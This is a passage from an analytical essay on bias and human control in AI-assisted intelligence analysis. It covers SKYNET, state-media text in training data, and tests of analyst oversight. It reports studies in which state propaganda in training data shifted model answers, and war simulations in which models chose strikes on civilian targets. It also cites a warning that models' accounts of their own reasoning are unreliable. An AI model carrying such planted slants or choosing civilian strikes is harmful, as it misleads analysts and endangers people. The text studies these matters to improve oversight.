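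Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this lets companies judge themselves, because complaints about a biased answer go to the company that made the model and the guidance doesn't require an independent test. Hickok gives Grok as an example. A coalition that includes Hickok's own organisation told the budget office that Grok breaks the order's rules, citing conspiratorial content and Holocaust-denial talking points. The administration kept expanding the use of Grok anyway, including on a Pentagon platform that serves more than three million people.

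The Pentagon went further in January 2026, when its AI strategy banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", according to Defense One (2026). Defense secretary Pete Hegseth has defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" used securely and lawfully, as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for buying models. A critic in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity could mean "when assessing adversary intentions". The question is fair because a benchmark needs an answer key, and for a foreign leader's intentions, unlike a missile's range, that key would have to come from somebody's assessment.

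Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* points out that Trump's view of bias is the inverse of his predecessor's, which emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination. A model could therefore be judged unbiased under one president and biased under the next, even if its outputs stayed the same. In June 2026 NSPM-11 extended a ban on ideological bias to national security AI, again without defining such bias, so officials appointed by the president decide what counts as ideological. The same kind of official decided that a report on contraceptive shortages was biased, a judgement that software could not have made for them, whether or not it was right.

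### Whether a machine's bias is easier to correct

A better argument for automation than neutrality is that machines' biases are easier to find and fix than people's. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued this in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). To expose discrimination by employers, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent out nearly 5,000 invented résumés, some with names that sounded Black and some with names that sounded white. Researchers can run such tests on a program directly, as often as they like.

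In intelligence, a tester could take 1,000 sets of reports about troop movements, swap the names of two countries and compare the model's answers. Suppose the model rates an attack as likely in 60% of cases for one country and 52% for the other. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large with 1,000 cases for each country, but it easily could with ten. An agency would struggle to get even ten analysts to judge the same reports twice without noticing. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* likewise calls for tests that reveal whether models have tendencies that could skew decisions, such as excessive aggression.

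Models are also easier to correct than analysts. Developers can retrain a model and run the same 1,000 cases again the next day. Analysts still have mindsets, even though Heuer's book has been available to them since 1999.

This is a strong reason to use machines for some work, but only where somebody runs the tests. An agency that relies on the seller's summary doesn't get this advantage. The tester also needs to know what the right answer looks like. If one of the two countries really does attack its neighbours more often, a gap of eight points may be accurate, and "correcting" it would make the model worse. Someone has to decide which differences are legitimate, so testing needs human judgement, and probably a lot of it to be done well. The ability to retrain a model overnight is also as useful to an official who wants a slant as to one who wants to remove it.

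### Comparisons of AI and human forecasters

Forecasting avoids part of this difficulty because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

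The Strategist's *The future of intelligence analysis* (2017) predicted that the writer Mark Gilchrist would eventually lose his wager that computers would never provide greater certainty than a team of good analysts. But it also argued that AI suits puzzles, which more information can solve, while mysteries such as a leader's intentions need an expert's judgement.

Machines have since come close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025 it reported scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best language model, which had already passed the general public. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if the trend continued, give or take a year or more. Models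 have improved greatly since then, so an agency shouldn't assume that its analysts are still better at such questions.

AI can also improve people's own forecasts. GWAIPA's *LLMs to Fill the Void* cites a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues as evidence that language models reduce cognitive biases. The experiment measured accuracy, however. Among 991 participants, those who could consult a model prompted to forecast well were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker assistant. The researchers also built a version that was meant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how common such events are in general), and it improved accuracy by a similar amount. So an assistant can make its users more accurate without being neutral.

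Forecasting scores are limited evidence about intelligence analysis. The test questions are public and precise, and their answers are known by a set date, but a minister may want to know why an army moved its launchers, and the true reason may stay secret for decades. Nobody in these tests is trying to deceive the forecaster, either. An average score can also hide bias. A model that always predicts an attack by one country could still rank near the top if its forecasts of elections and prices were excellent. To detect the bias, an agency would have to score the forecasts separately for each country, and wait until there were enough cases in which war had or had not broken out.

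## Bias built into data and models

Embedded bias is a systematic error or slant that enters through data, labels, design or training and recurs across outputs. For example, a model that keeps predicting that one country will start a war might have learned this bias from its training text or from a lopsided set of reports that an agency gave it. When a program counts launchers, its random mistakes partly cancel out, but if it misses launchers parked under trees, its counts for forested areas will be too low every time.

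### How bias gets in

In the launcher example, bias could enter by at least six routes:

- Collection may be uneven. If satellites photograph the northern border daily and the southern one weekly, the program will report more activity in the north even if the army is equally busy in both places.
- The program may handle some places or languages badly, however much material the agency collects, as with the dialect spoken around the depot.
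- Labels may be wrong or circular. The label on the school in Minab was wrong because it was out of date. A label is circular if an agency files a shed as "missile storage" because a program flagged it, then trains the next program on that file.
- The program may rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the agency wants to know. Fuel deliveries can stand in for a plan to attack, but an army also needs fuel for an exercise.
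- A language model may learn a slant from its training text. If most of what it learned about a border dispute came from one side, it may present that side's account as background.
- An adversary may plant material. The neighbouring state could build plywood launchers for the satellites to photograph, or publish hundreds of articles about an invented exercise for foreign software to collect.

These routes can also combine, as when a feedback loop between clicks and collection makes uneven coverage worse.

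Proxies are hardest to avoid when an agency wants to know people's intentions. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes a program that searched images of 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched human accuracy, at 90%, and worked eighty times faster. That program could look for the sites themselves, whereas one that searches phone records for people working for a terrorist group has to go by what such people tend to do, because the records don't show who they work for. Blanchard and Taddeo report that commentators are mostly pessimistic about predictions below the level of a whole population.

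### The arithmetic of rare targets

Even a small error rate can produce a great many false alarms when the thing sought is rare. Suppose an agency searches 10 million people for 100 real targets. Its program finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. But 0.1% of nearly 10 million is about 10,000 people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

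Only 90 of about 10,090 flags are right, which is less than 1%. In general, the share of flags that are right is

(*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of people who are targets (the base rate), *d* is the share of targets that the program finds, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Schneier, in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, lists the same three quantities as the ones needed to judge mass surveillance. An agency that publishes only its program's overall accuracy leaves out most of this. The program in the example judges 99.9% of people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999% of them.

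In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, Schneier considers a more extreme search, for ten terrorist plots among a trillion events. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent event in 100 would raise a billion false alarms for every plot it found. Schneier concludes that the rarity of plots makes even accurate systems useless. That is probably too strong for the smaller search, where a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a target and a flagged person has about a 1 in 112 chance, so the flags make a useful shortlist. If investigators then applied a second check that kept 90% of the targets and wrongly passed 1% of the innocent people, they would be left with 81 targets and about 100 others.

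The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to the program's. If both depend on travel records, both will probably flag an innocent person who travels like a target.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 1 million of the 10 million people belong to a minority that often crosses the border to visit relatives. The program wrongly flags 0.4% of them and 0.1% of the other 9 million, or about 4,000 innocent people in the minority and 9,000 outside it. The minority makes up 10% of the population but receives about 31% of the false alarms, a disparity that the overall rate of 0.13% does not show.

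The agency might reply that the minority contains more of the targets. If it contained 31 of the 100, and the program found the same share of targets in both groups, a flag would be about equally reliable in each. But an innocent member of the minority would still be four times as likely to come under suspicion as an innocent person outside it. When targets are more common in one group, a program that finds the same share of them in each can't make its flags equally reliable and also flag innocent people at the same rate, unless it raises no false alarms. Somebody has to choose between the two standards, and that choice involves values as much as setting a threshold does. The agency would also need good evidence for the figure of 31, because a count of past suspects might only reflect whom it used to watch.

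### SKYNET

The NSA ran a search of this kind in Pakistan, under the name SKYNET, to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes how analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers and looked for others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million. They described each phone with 80 measurements drawn from metadata, the records of where a phone goes and whom it contacts. The Intercept (2015) quotes a second presentation that listed behaviour of interest, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, frequent changes of SIM card, visits to airports, and only receiving calls.

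To test a method, the analysts hid one courier at a time, trained the program on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the hidden one compared with 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They reported the false-alarm rate at a threshold that missed half of the couriers:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Equivalent among 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
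| Chance | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.6 expected |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

If Pakistan had 100 such couriers and the program found 50, about one in 2,000 people flagged would be a courier at the 0.18% rate, and about one in 90 at the 0.008% rate. Both rates are unreliable because the threshold that catches half of seven people depends on the scores of one or two of them.

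The improvement in the last row also involved circular labels. To get more examples, analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A program trained on those numbers learns partly what analysts already found interesting. The slides present the result as an advance, but the score for placing the hidden couriers near the very top of the list got slightly worse, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14.

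The presentation also described it as a good sign that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance. This is far better than chance, but it measures agreement with the NSA's earlier suspicions. If those suspicions came partly from travel patterns, a program that looks for travel patterns would give the same phones high scores whether or not the suspicions were correct.

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and gave his terrorism watch-list number. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied being a member. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with him as a journalist. If so, the error was in treating his behaviour as a sign of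 membership, though the program may have measured that behaviour accurately. A reporter who covers militants visits the same cities as their couriers and calls some of the same people.

The Intercept points out that Zaidan seems to have been on the watch list before SKYNET scored him, so the program probably did not put him there. But an analyst who saw his high score next to the watch-list entry could easily have taken the score as confirmation.

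Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the work "bad science" in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* He objected that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the program on the same records. The slides show that the analysts left each courier out of the training data when testing on that courier, which partly answers the second objection, but they don't make clear whether the ordinary phones were also kept separate. Ball told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good method but that its training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. The seven couriers the agency had identified may well behave differently from those who had avoided notice.

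How the NSA used the results is still in dispute. Some coverage linked SKYNET to drone strikes, and Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether officials had used SKYNET's output to choose targets at all. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that they probably used such analysis as one of several sources rather than relying on it alone. The size of the list supports this, because no agency could strike or even closely watch 99,000 people. The findings are also labeled preliminary in the slides.

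A score can have too much influence even when it is only one source among several. Just Security warns that metadata analysis could replace an assessment of what a person has done, especially where reliable sources on the ground are few. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the program. Zaidan later sued the US government, arguing that the SKYNET listing made it plausible that he was on a kill list. According to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump*, the court dismissed him from the case for lack of standing, which left the program's use unresolved.

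### What language models learn from state media

Analysts chose SKYNET's training examples and could have reviewed them one by one. Nobody can review a language model's training text this way, so its slant depends partly on which publishers make their work easy to collect.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a large open collection of web pages for training models. They count both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets as state media. Among the English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped after 2024 mainly because independent outlets blocked the programs that copy web pages, not because controlled outlets suddenly published much more.

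State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so most of what a model learns in English comes from elsewhere. The researchers got the 93% figure by applying 2025 classifications to every year, and the parent agency of Voice of America had just moved from "independent" to "controlled". With the 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media's share is much larger in some smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. More than half of the Uyghur state-media pages come from controlled outlets, so these outlets supply about a tenth of the collection's Uyghur pages. An analyst who asks a model in Uyghur about events in Xinjiang may be drawing on a rather narrow set of publishers.

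Coverage of the war in Ukraine is uneven. Li and colleagues analysed 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets but only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. A program that accepted the most frequent version would choose the Russian one because Russian outlets publish more in English.

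*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how such text can affect a model's answers. The researchers searched the Chinese part of another open training collection for long passages matching about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had either scripted or selected for an official app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the text was in their training data.

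The researchers then gave copies of Llama 2, an older open model, extra training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same events, or on a random sample of Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

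Commercial models show the same pattern. In a pre-registered test, GPT-3.5 gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers report that they replicated the memorisation, language and cross-country results with the newest models available.

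The experiment is good evidence that this kind of text can shift a model, but the results for commercial models are weaker evidence of the cause. People who write in Chinese might praise China more even without state direction, and companies don't disclose their full training data. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single one of their studies is decisive. Whatever the cause, an analyst who asks in the local language may get more local knowledge but may also get more of the local government's view, and won't be able to tell from the answer which is which.

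### Planted propaganda

Waight and colleagues think governments have so far influenced models mostly unintentionally. Someone could also do it deliberately. In February 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites this network as a reason for filtering training data. Its developers blocked known propaganda sites in every language and filtered Russian-language text by topic.

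Blocking every known government or news site would have removed only 12% of the matched documents in Waight and colleagues' study, leaving the other 88% in place. This may also help explain why Li and colleagues found that state outlets supply only 0.2% of Chinese web pages, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The two studies used different collections, so the close match may be luck. Still, an audit that counts only the original publishers can miss most of the copied text.

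Filtering propaganda out of training data also makes a model less useful for some intelligence work. An analyst studying Russian propaganda needs a model that can describe what it claims. It might be better to keep some propaganda in the data and label its source, if training can preserve the link between each claim and its publisher.

Planted text can also influence a model after training, if the model searches for documents before it answers. Li and colleagues tested this on four older models, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. When the search covered only outlets from the country whose language the question was in, answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest when the models read the country's English articles, which are written for foreign readers. Searching outlets from all the rival claimants made answers more consistent across languages.

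The same experiment shows how hard it is to find a neutral standard for such tests. The researchers measured factual accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia. Unsurprisingly, Wikipedia articles raised this score in seven of eight comparisons, while state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two. Pooling the rival claims gave the most consistent answers but the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Wikipedia may well be more reliable than state media on most of these territories, but an answer that differs from it on a disputed border isn't necessarily wrong.

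There is good evidence that state-written text gets into training data and can change a model's answers. It is much less clear how far a deliberate campaign like Portal Kombat has succeeded, because the number of websites it runs measures only its effort. An intelligence agency can keep public websites out of its classified systems, but that wouldn't protect it from false reports by its own sources, such as Curveball's account of Iraqi laboratories.

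### Testing for regional bias

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models treat regions differently by changing only the region in a simulated air conflict, which was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Three models each ran 30 simulations, ten per region. In each simulation, a single model controlled six unnamed countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Some strikes hit civilian targets, such as hospitals, while others hit "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations.

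| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Average civilian strikes | Average dual-use strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The model mattered much more than the region. Regional differences were not significant for civilian strikes, but a few were for dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea.

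This is weak evidence of regional bias, but it isn't strong evidence that models are free of it. Ten simulations per model and region are too few to detect a modest difference. Drinkall left the countries unnamed to keep the models from acting on expectations about real ones, so the test couldn't reveal a prejudice against, say, Iran. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Companies have also replaced these models since. The simulations tested planning rather than analysis, and swapping the country names in reports of troop movements would test analysis better.

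### What tests find and what they miss

Developers normally test a program on examples they kept out of its training. This shows whether the program merely memorised the training examples, but not whether those examples were flawed, because both sets usually come from the same collection.

If 1,000 test pictures include 50 fertiliser sheds at former bases, and an old database labels all of them "missile storage", a program that has learned the database's mistake could score 100%, while one that identified every picture correctly would score 95%. An agency choosing by score would pick the worse program. More pictures from the same database wouldn't help. The agency would have to check a sample against a different source, such as recent photographs or a person who has visited the sites. A random check of 200 pictures would find about ten of the wrong labels.

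Each kind of bias needs a somewhat different test:

| Source of bias | A test that can find it | When the test would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven collection | Compare the number of reports with how often the agency looked at each place | Nobody recorded where the agency didn't look |
| Weak coverage | Score each language, region and type of terrain separately | The test has too few examples from the weak area |
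| Wrong or circular labels | Recheck a sample using independent sources | The new labels come from the old files |
| Proxies | Include innocent people who behave like targets | The test uses only randomly chosen people |
| Learned slant | Change only the country or the language of a question | The model has the same slant in every version |
| Planted material | Trace each claim to its origin, or remove suspect documents and run the question again | Copies look like independent sources |

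The published test of SKYNET would have missed the system's problem with proxies. The analysts compared couriers' phones with randomly chosen phones, almost none of which belong to reporters who cover militants. The false-alarm rate was 0.18% across the population, but it could be far higher among reporters, aid workers or long-distance drivers and barely change that overall figure.

Scoring groups separately also takes more data than people may expect. In the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 innocent people would include about 1,000 from the minority, and a false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about four false alarms. The actual number could easily be one or eight by chance. With 50,000 people from each group, there would be about 200 false alarms in the minority and 50 outside it, a difference that would be easy to see.

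### Why several models may err together

An agency might try to catch one model's bias by asking others, as Pfaff recommends. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. As with search programs, their agreement is worth less if they make the same mistakes:

| Relation between the models' mistakes | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2.8% | 0.1% |
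| Half of each model's mistakes shared by all three | about 6% | about 5% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% |

If the mistakes are unrelated, all three models will be wrong on only one question in 1,000. If the models share half of their mistakes, all three will be wrong on about one question in 20. An analyst who saw three matching answers could then be far too confident, and could not tell from the answers whether the models shared mistakes.

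Different models probably share some mistakes. The open collections in both state-media studies draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and one of the largest sources of training text. Several commercial models could complete the same Chinese state phrases, which suggests that they had learned from some of the same material. Models may also share faults unrelated to training if they rely on the same outdated database or the same 200 selected reports.

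However, models do not always behave alike. In Drinkall's simulations, Llama ordered nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, though all three models chose dual-use targets at similar rates. Models might disagree usefully on one kind of question and share a bias on another. Nobody seems to have published data on how often leading models make the same mistakes on intelligence questions. An agency could estimate this from old cases whose answers it now knows, by counting how often the models were wrong together and comparing that with the rate expected by chance. It would need cases that the models had not seen in training, and a source for the answers other than the files the models had read.

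## How to tell real control from nominal control

Agencies can test the people who use a model as well as the model itself. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that analysts change or reject. A low rate can mean that analysts approve whatever arrives, or that they check carefully and the model is accurate.

### Why the override rate proves so little

Suppose three analysts each review 1,000 drafts and reject 20 of them:

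| | Wrong drafts received | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful analyst, accurate program | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Passive analyst, poor program | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Analyst who rejects at random, poor program | 200 | 4 | 16 | 2% |

The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

As before, *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of errors reviewers catch, and *r* is the share of correct items they wrongly reject. An overseer who knows only the total can't work out any of the three.

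A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because the analyst may be rejecting correct drafts. A change in the rate can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications overrode its advice less often, but were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

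To learn more, an overseer has to know which outputs were wrong. In intelligence work, the truth may take years to emerge, so the most useful tests include cases where somebody already knows the answer.

### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. Otherwise, the system records a miss.

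A supervisor could do the same with drafts about the missile launchers, for instance by changing "three launchers" to "thirteen", giving an old label a recent date, or cutting the one intercept that contradicts the rest. The software would have to withdraw each planted error as soon as the analyst signed the draft, or it could reach the minister. Using copies of old drafts would be safer, but analysts who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully.

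Suppose an analyst sees 50 planted errors over several months and catches 20, a catch rate of 40%. Chance affects such a small sample, so the overseer also needs a range. One standard formula for a 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate (0.4), *n* is the number of planted errors (50) and *z* is 1.96. The result is about 28% to 54%.

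That is enough to reject a claim that the analyst catches 80% of such errors. It doesn't show whether the analyst catches more or fewer than half. It also doesn't show that the analyst does worse than a colleague who caught 25, since chance could easily produce a gap of five. Narrowing the range to about five points either way would take some 370 planted errors. An analyst who reviewed 40 drafts a day, one of them altered, would need 74 working weeks to review that many. Ten analysts could do it in under eight weeks, but the result would be a catch rate for the team, not for each analyst.

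The average may also hide the most important weakness. If 25 of the errors were altered numbers and 25 were missing intercepts, the analyst might have caught 18 of the altered numbers but only two of the missing intercepts. The overseer should also count how many correct drafts the analyst rejected, because someone who rejects 40% of all drafts at random will catch about 40% of the errors.

A catch rate alone doesn't explain why an analyst misses errors, but a second round of testing can help explain why. If the rate rises to 80% when the analyst has an hour per draft instead of a minute, the problem is mainly workload. If it rises only when the analyst can open the original intercepts, the problem is lack of access. With either result, the agency would know what to change and would find it harder to blame the analyst.

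*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence for this kind of test. It covers about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. About 100 planted images per screener gave a rough ranking, provided the images were hard enough. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, required about 214 on average.

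The researchers compared these scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores did reflect some skill at finding real items. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, and an agency should likewise expect its analysts to miss a larger share of real errors than of planted ones.

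This may be partly because some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, although these had only a small effect on detection. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. But planting has a useful side effect, because people tend to overlook very rare things and planted threats give them more to find.

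It is uncertain how well the method would transfer to intelligence, and nobody seems to have published results from planting errors in intelligence drafts. Screeners can learn to recognise a knife by its shape, but a draft shows no sign that an intercept is missing. The method also suits errors of fact better than errors of judgement, because a tester who changes "probably" to "almost certainly" may not know which is right.

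### Judging before seeing the output

An overseer can measure the machine's influence by having analysts write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Suppose an analyst writes that the launchers are 70% likely to be on an exercise, then signs a machine's draft that predicts an attack. The analyst may have a good reason for the change, such as an intercept they had overlooked. If analysts regularly switch to the machine's answer and can't say why, their control is probably nominal.

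It is less clear whether judging first also improves decisions. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found that people did better on brain teasers when they had to attempt them before getting AI help, but it did not test real-world decisions. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022), an earlier study of radiology, found that people who gave a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling when to trust it. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

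*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study of whether seeing the evidence before an AI's answer has a lasting benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise checking health claims in different ways, with some seeing the AI's answer first and others seeing the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group and possibly did slightly worse. Because the AI's answers in the practice round were always correct, the study could not show whether seeing the evidence first helps people catch mistakes.

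Another option is to have a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

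But the gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. An agency could become more accurate overall and still accept more of the AI's errors. Which matters more depends on how much harm those errors do.

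Having analysts judge a case before they see the machine's answer works as a test only if nothing reveals that answer beforehand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could already see in their list of cases whether the AI had tagged an examination "normal". Some read the "normal" cases in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, mostly for convenience. An analyst gets a similar hint from a queue that puts the reports the program ranks highest at the top.

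Analysts who make their own judgment before reading the machine's summary lose the time the summary was meant to save. But an overseer who only wants to measure the machine's influence could require this for one report in twenty.

### Discarded reports and forgotten objections

Neither of these tests shows what a filter removed before the analyst began. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI can lead analysts to search the same haystack repeatedly instead of the whole field of haystacks. To check for this, someone has to read a sample of what the filter removed.

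A sample of discarded reports that contains no relevant ones can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example, a program discarded 9,800 reports, 20 of them relevant. An overseer who read 300 of the discarded reports at random, which would take ten hours at two minutes each, would have a 54% chance of finding none of the 20. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that the program had discarded fewer than about 100 relevant reports.

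Overseers can get more from the same ten hours by concentrating on reports that scored just below the threshold, and on languages or regions where the program has had little testing. They should still read some reports at random, because a program that processes a dialect poorly may give very low scores to the most important reports in that dialect. The case for this test is based on arithmetic, not trials with analysts, but no other test here would find the missing reports about the repair depot.

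Overseers can also follow objections through the system, for example by taking 50 corrections that analysts made last year and checking whether each one changed the report, the database entry and any later product that used the same claim. The analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab would have failed this test, because it never reached the target database. The test is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, since it checks whether a good reason against a result changes that result.

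An agency could also file a few well-founded objections itself and time the response. If a correction takes three weeks and the report goes out in two days, analysts can object, but their objections come too late to affect it. Someone also has to judge whether the objection was right, because a change isn't always an improvement.

Such a system should make objecting easy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the data-labelling experiment mentioned earlier, found that people accept more wrong suggestions when corrections take extra work. If analysts have to fill in a two-page form for every challenge, they may stop challenging, and the overseer's records will then show very few problems.

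### Recording what the machine contributed

Pfaff and Directive 505 both call for some disclosure of AI's part in a product, but a label such as "AI-assisted" covers anything from checking spelling to writing the main conclusion. The practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief propose a much more detailed record. For each item of information, it would show the source, the system action that brought the item to the analyst's attention, and every decision the analyst made about it. The system would also preserve each judgement as the analyst first made it, so that nobody could soften it later.

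If the launchers turned out to be lorries, a reviewer could use this record to find where the mistake began. The program might have mislabelled a picture, or the analyst might have given one intercept too much weight. Over many cases, the agency could also score judgements against what happened, to see whether analysts' changes made the machine drafts more accurate. The practitioners admit they have not yet shown this over a long period.

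They also warn that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion. A log should therefore contain what the software can record directly, such as the prompt, the documents the model opened, its first draft and the analyst's edits, rather than rely on the model's later explanation of why it wrote "probably".

Even with a complete log, counting the words that the analyst and the machine each wrote doesn't measure control. One analyst might check every sentence of a machine-written draft, while another writes every word but works from sources the machine selected. Ideas can also pass from the machine to the analyst without any copied text, as Bhat and colleagues found with their writing assistant. The log is better used alongside the other tests, for example to see whether an analyst who missed a planted error had opened the original intercept.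 It would be very sensitive, because a foreign spy could learn from the prompts what the agency wants to know.

### British and American proposals

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has tried to measure whether AI helps analysts and found formal experiments less useful than it had hoped. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) explains that intelligence staff rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently, and that there are often too few of them for a statistically significant result. Its guidance has eight principles:

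1. Let the analysts who use a system help define how to measure its success.
2. Ask where the data came from, why anyone produced it, and what could distort it.
3. Map the old and new computer systems and how they connect.
4. Study how analysts do the task, including the cues they use and the points at which they decide.
5. Settle the research ethics early.
6. Use a short questionnaire, such as NASA's Task Load Index, before and after introducing the AI to see how demanding the work feels.
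7. Make the system open about how it reached its answers.
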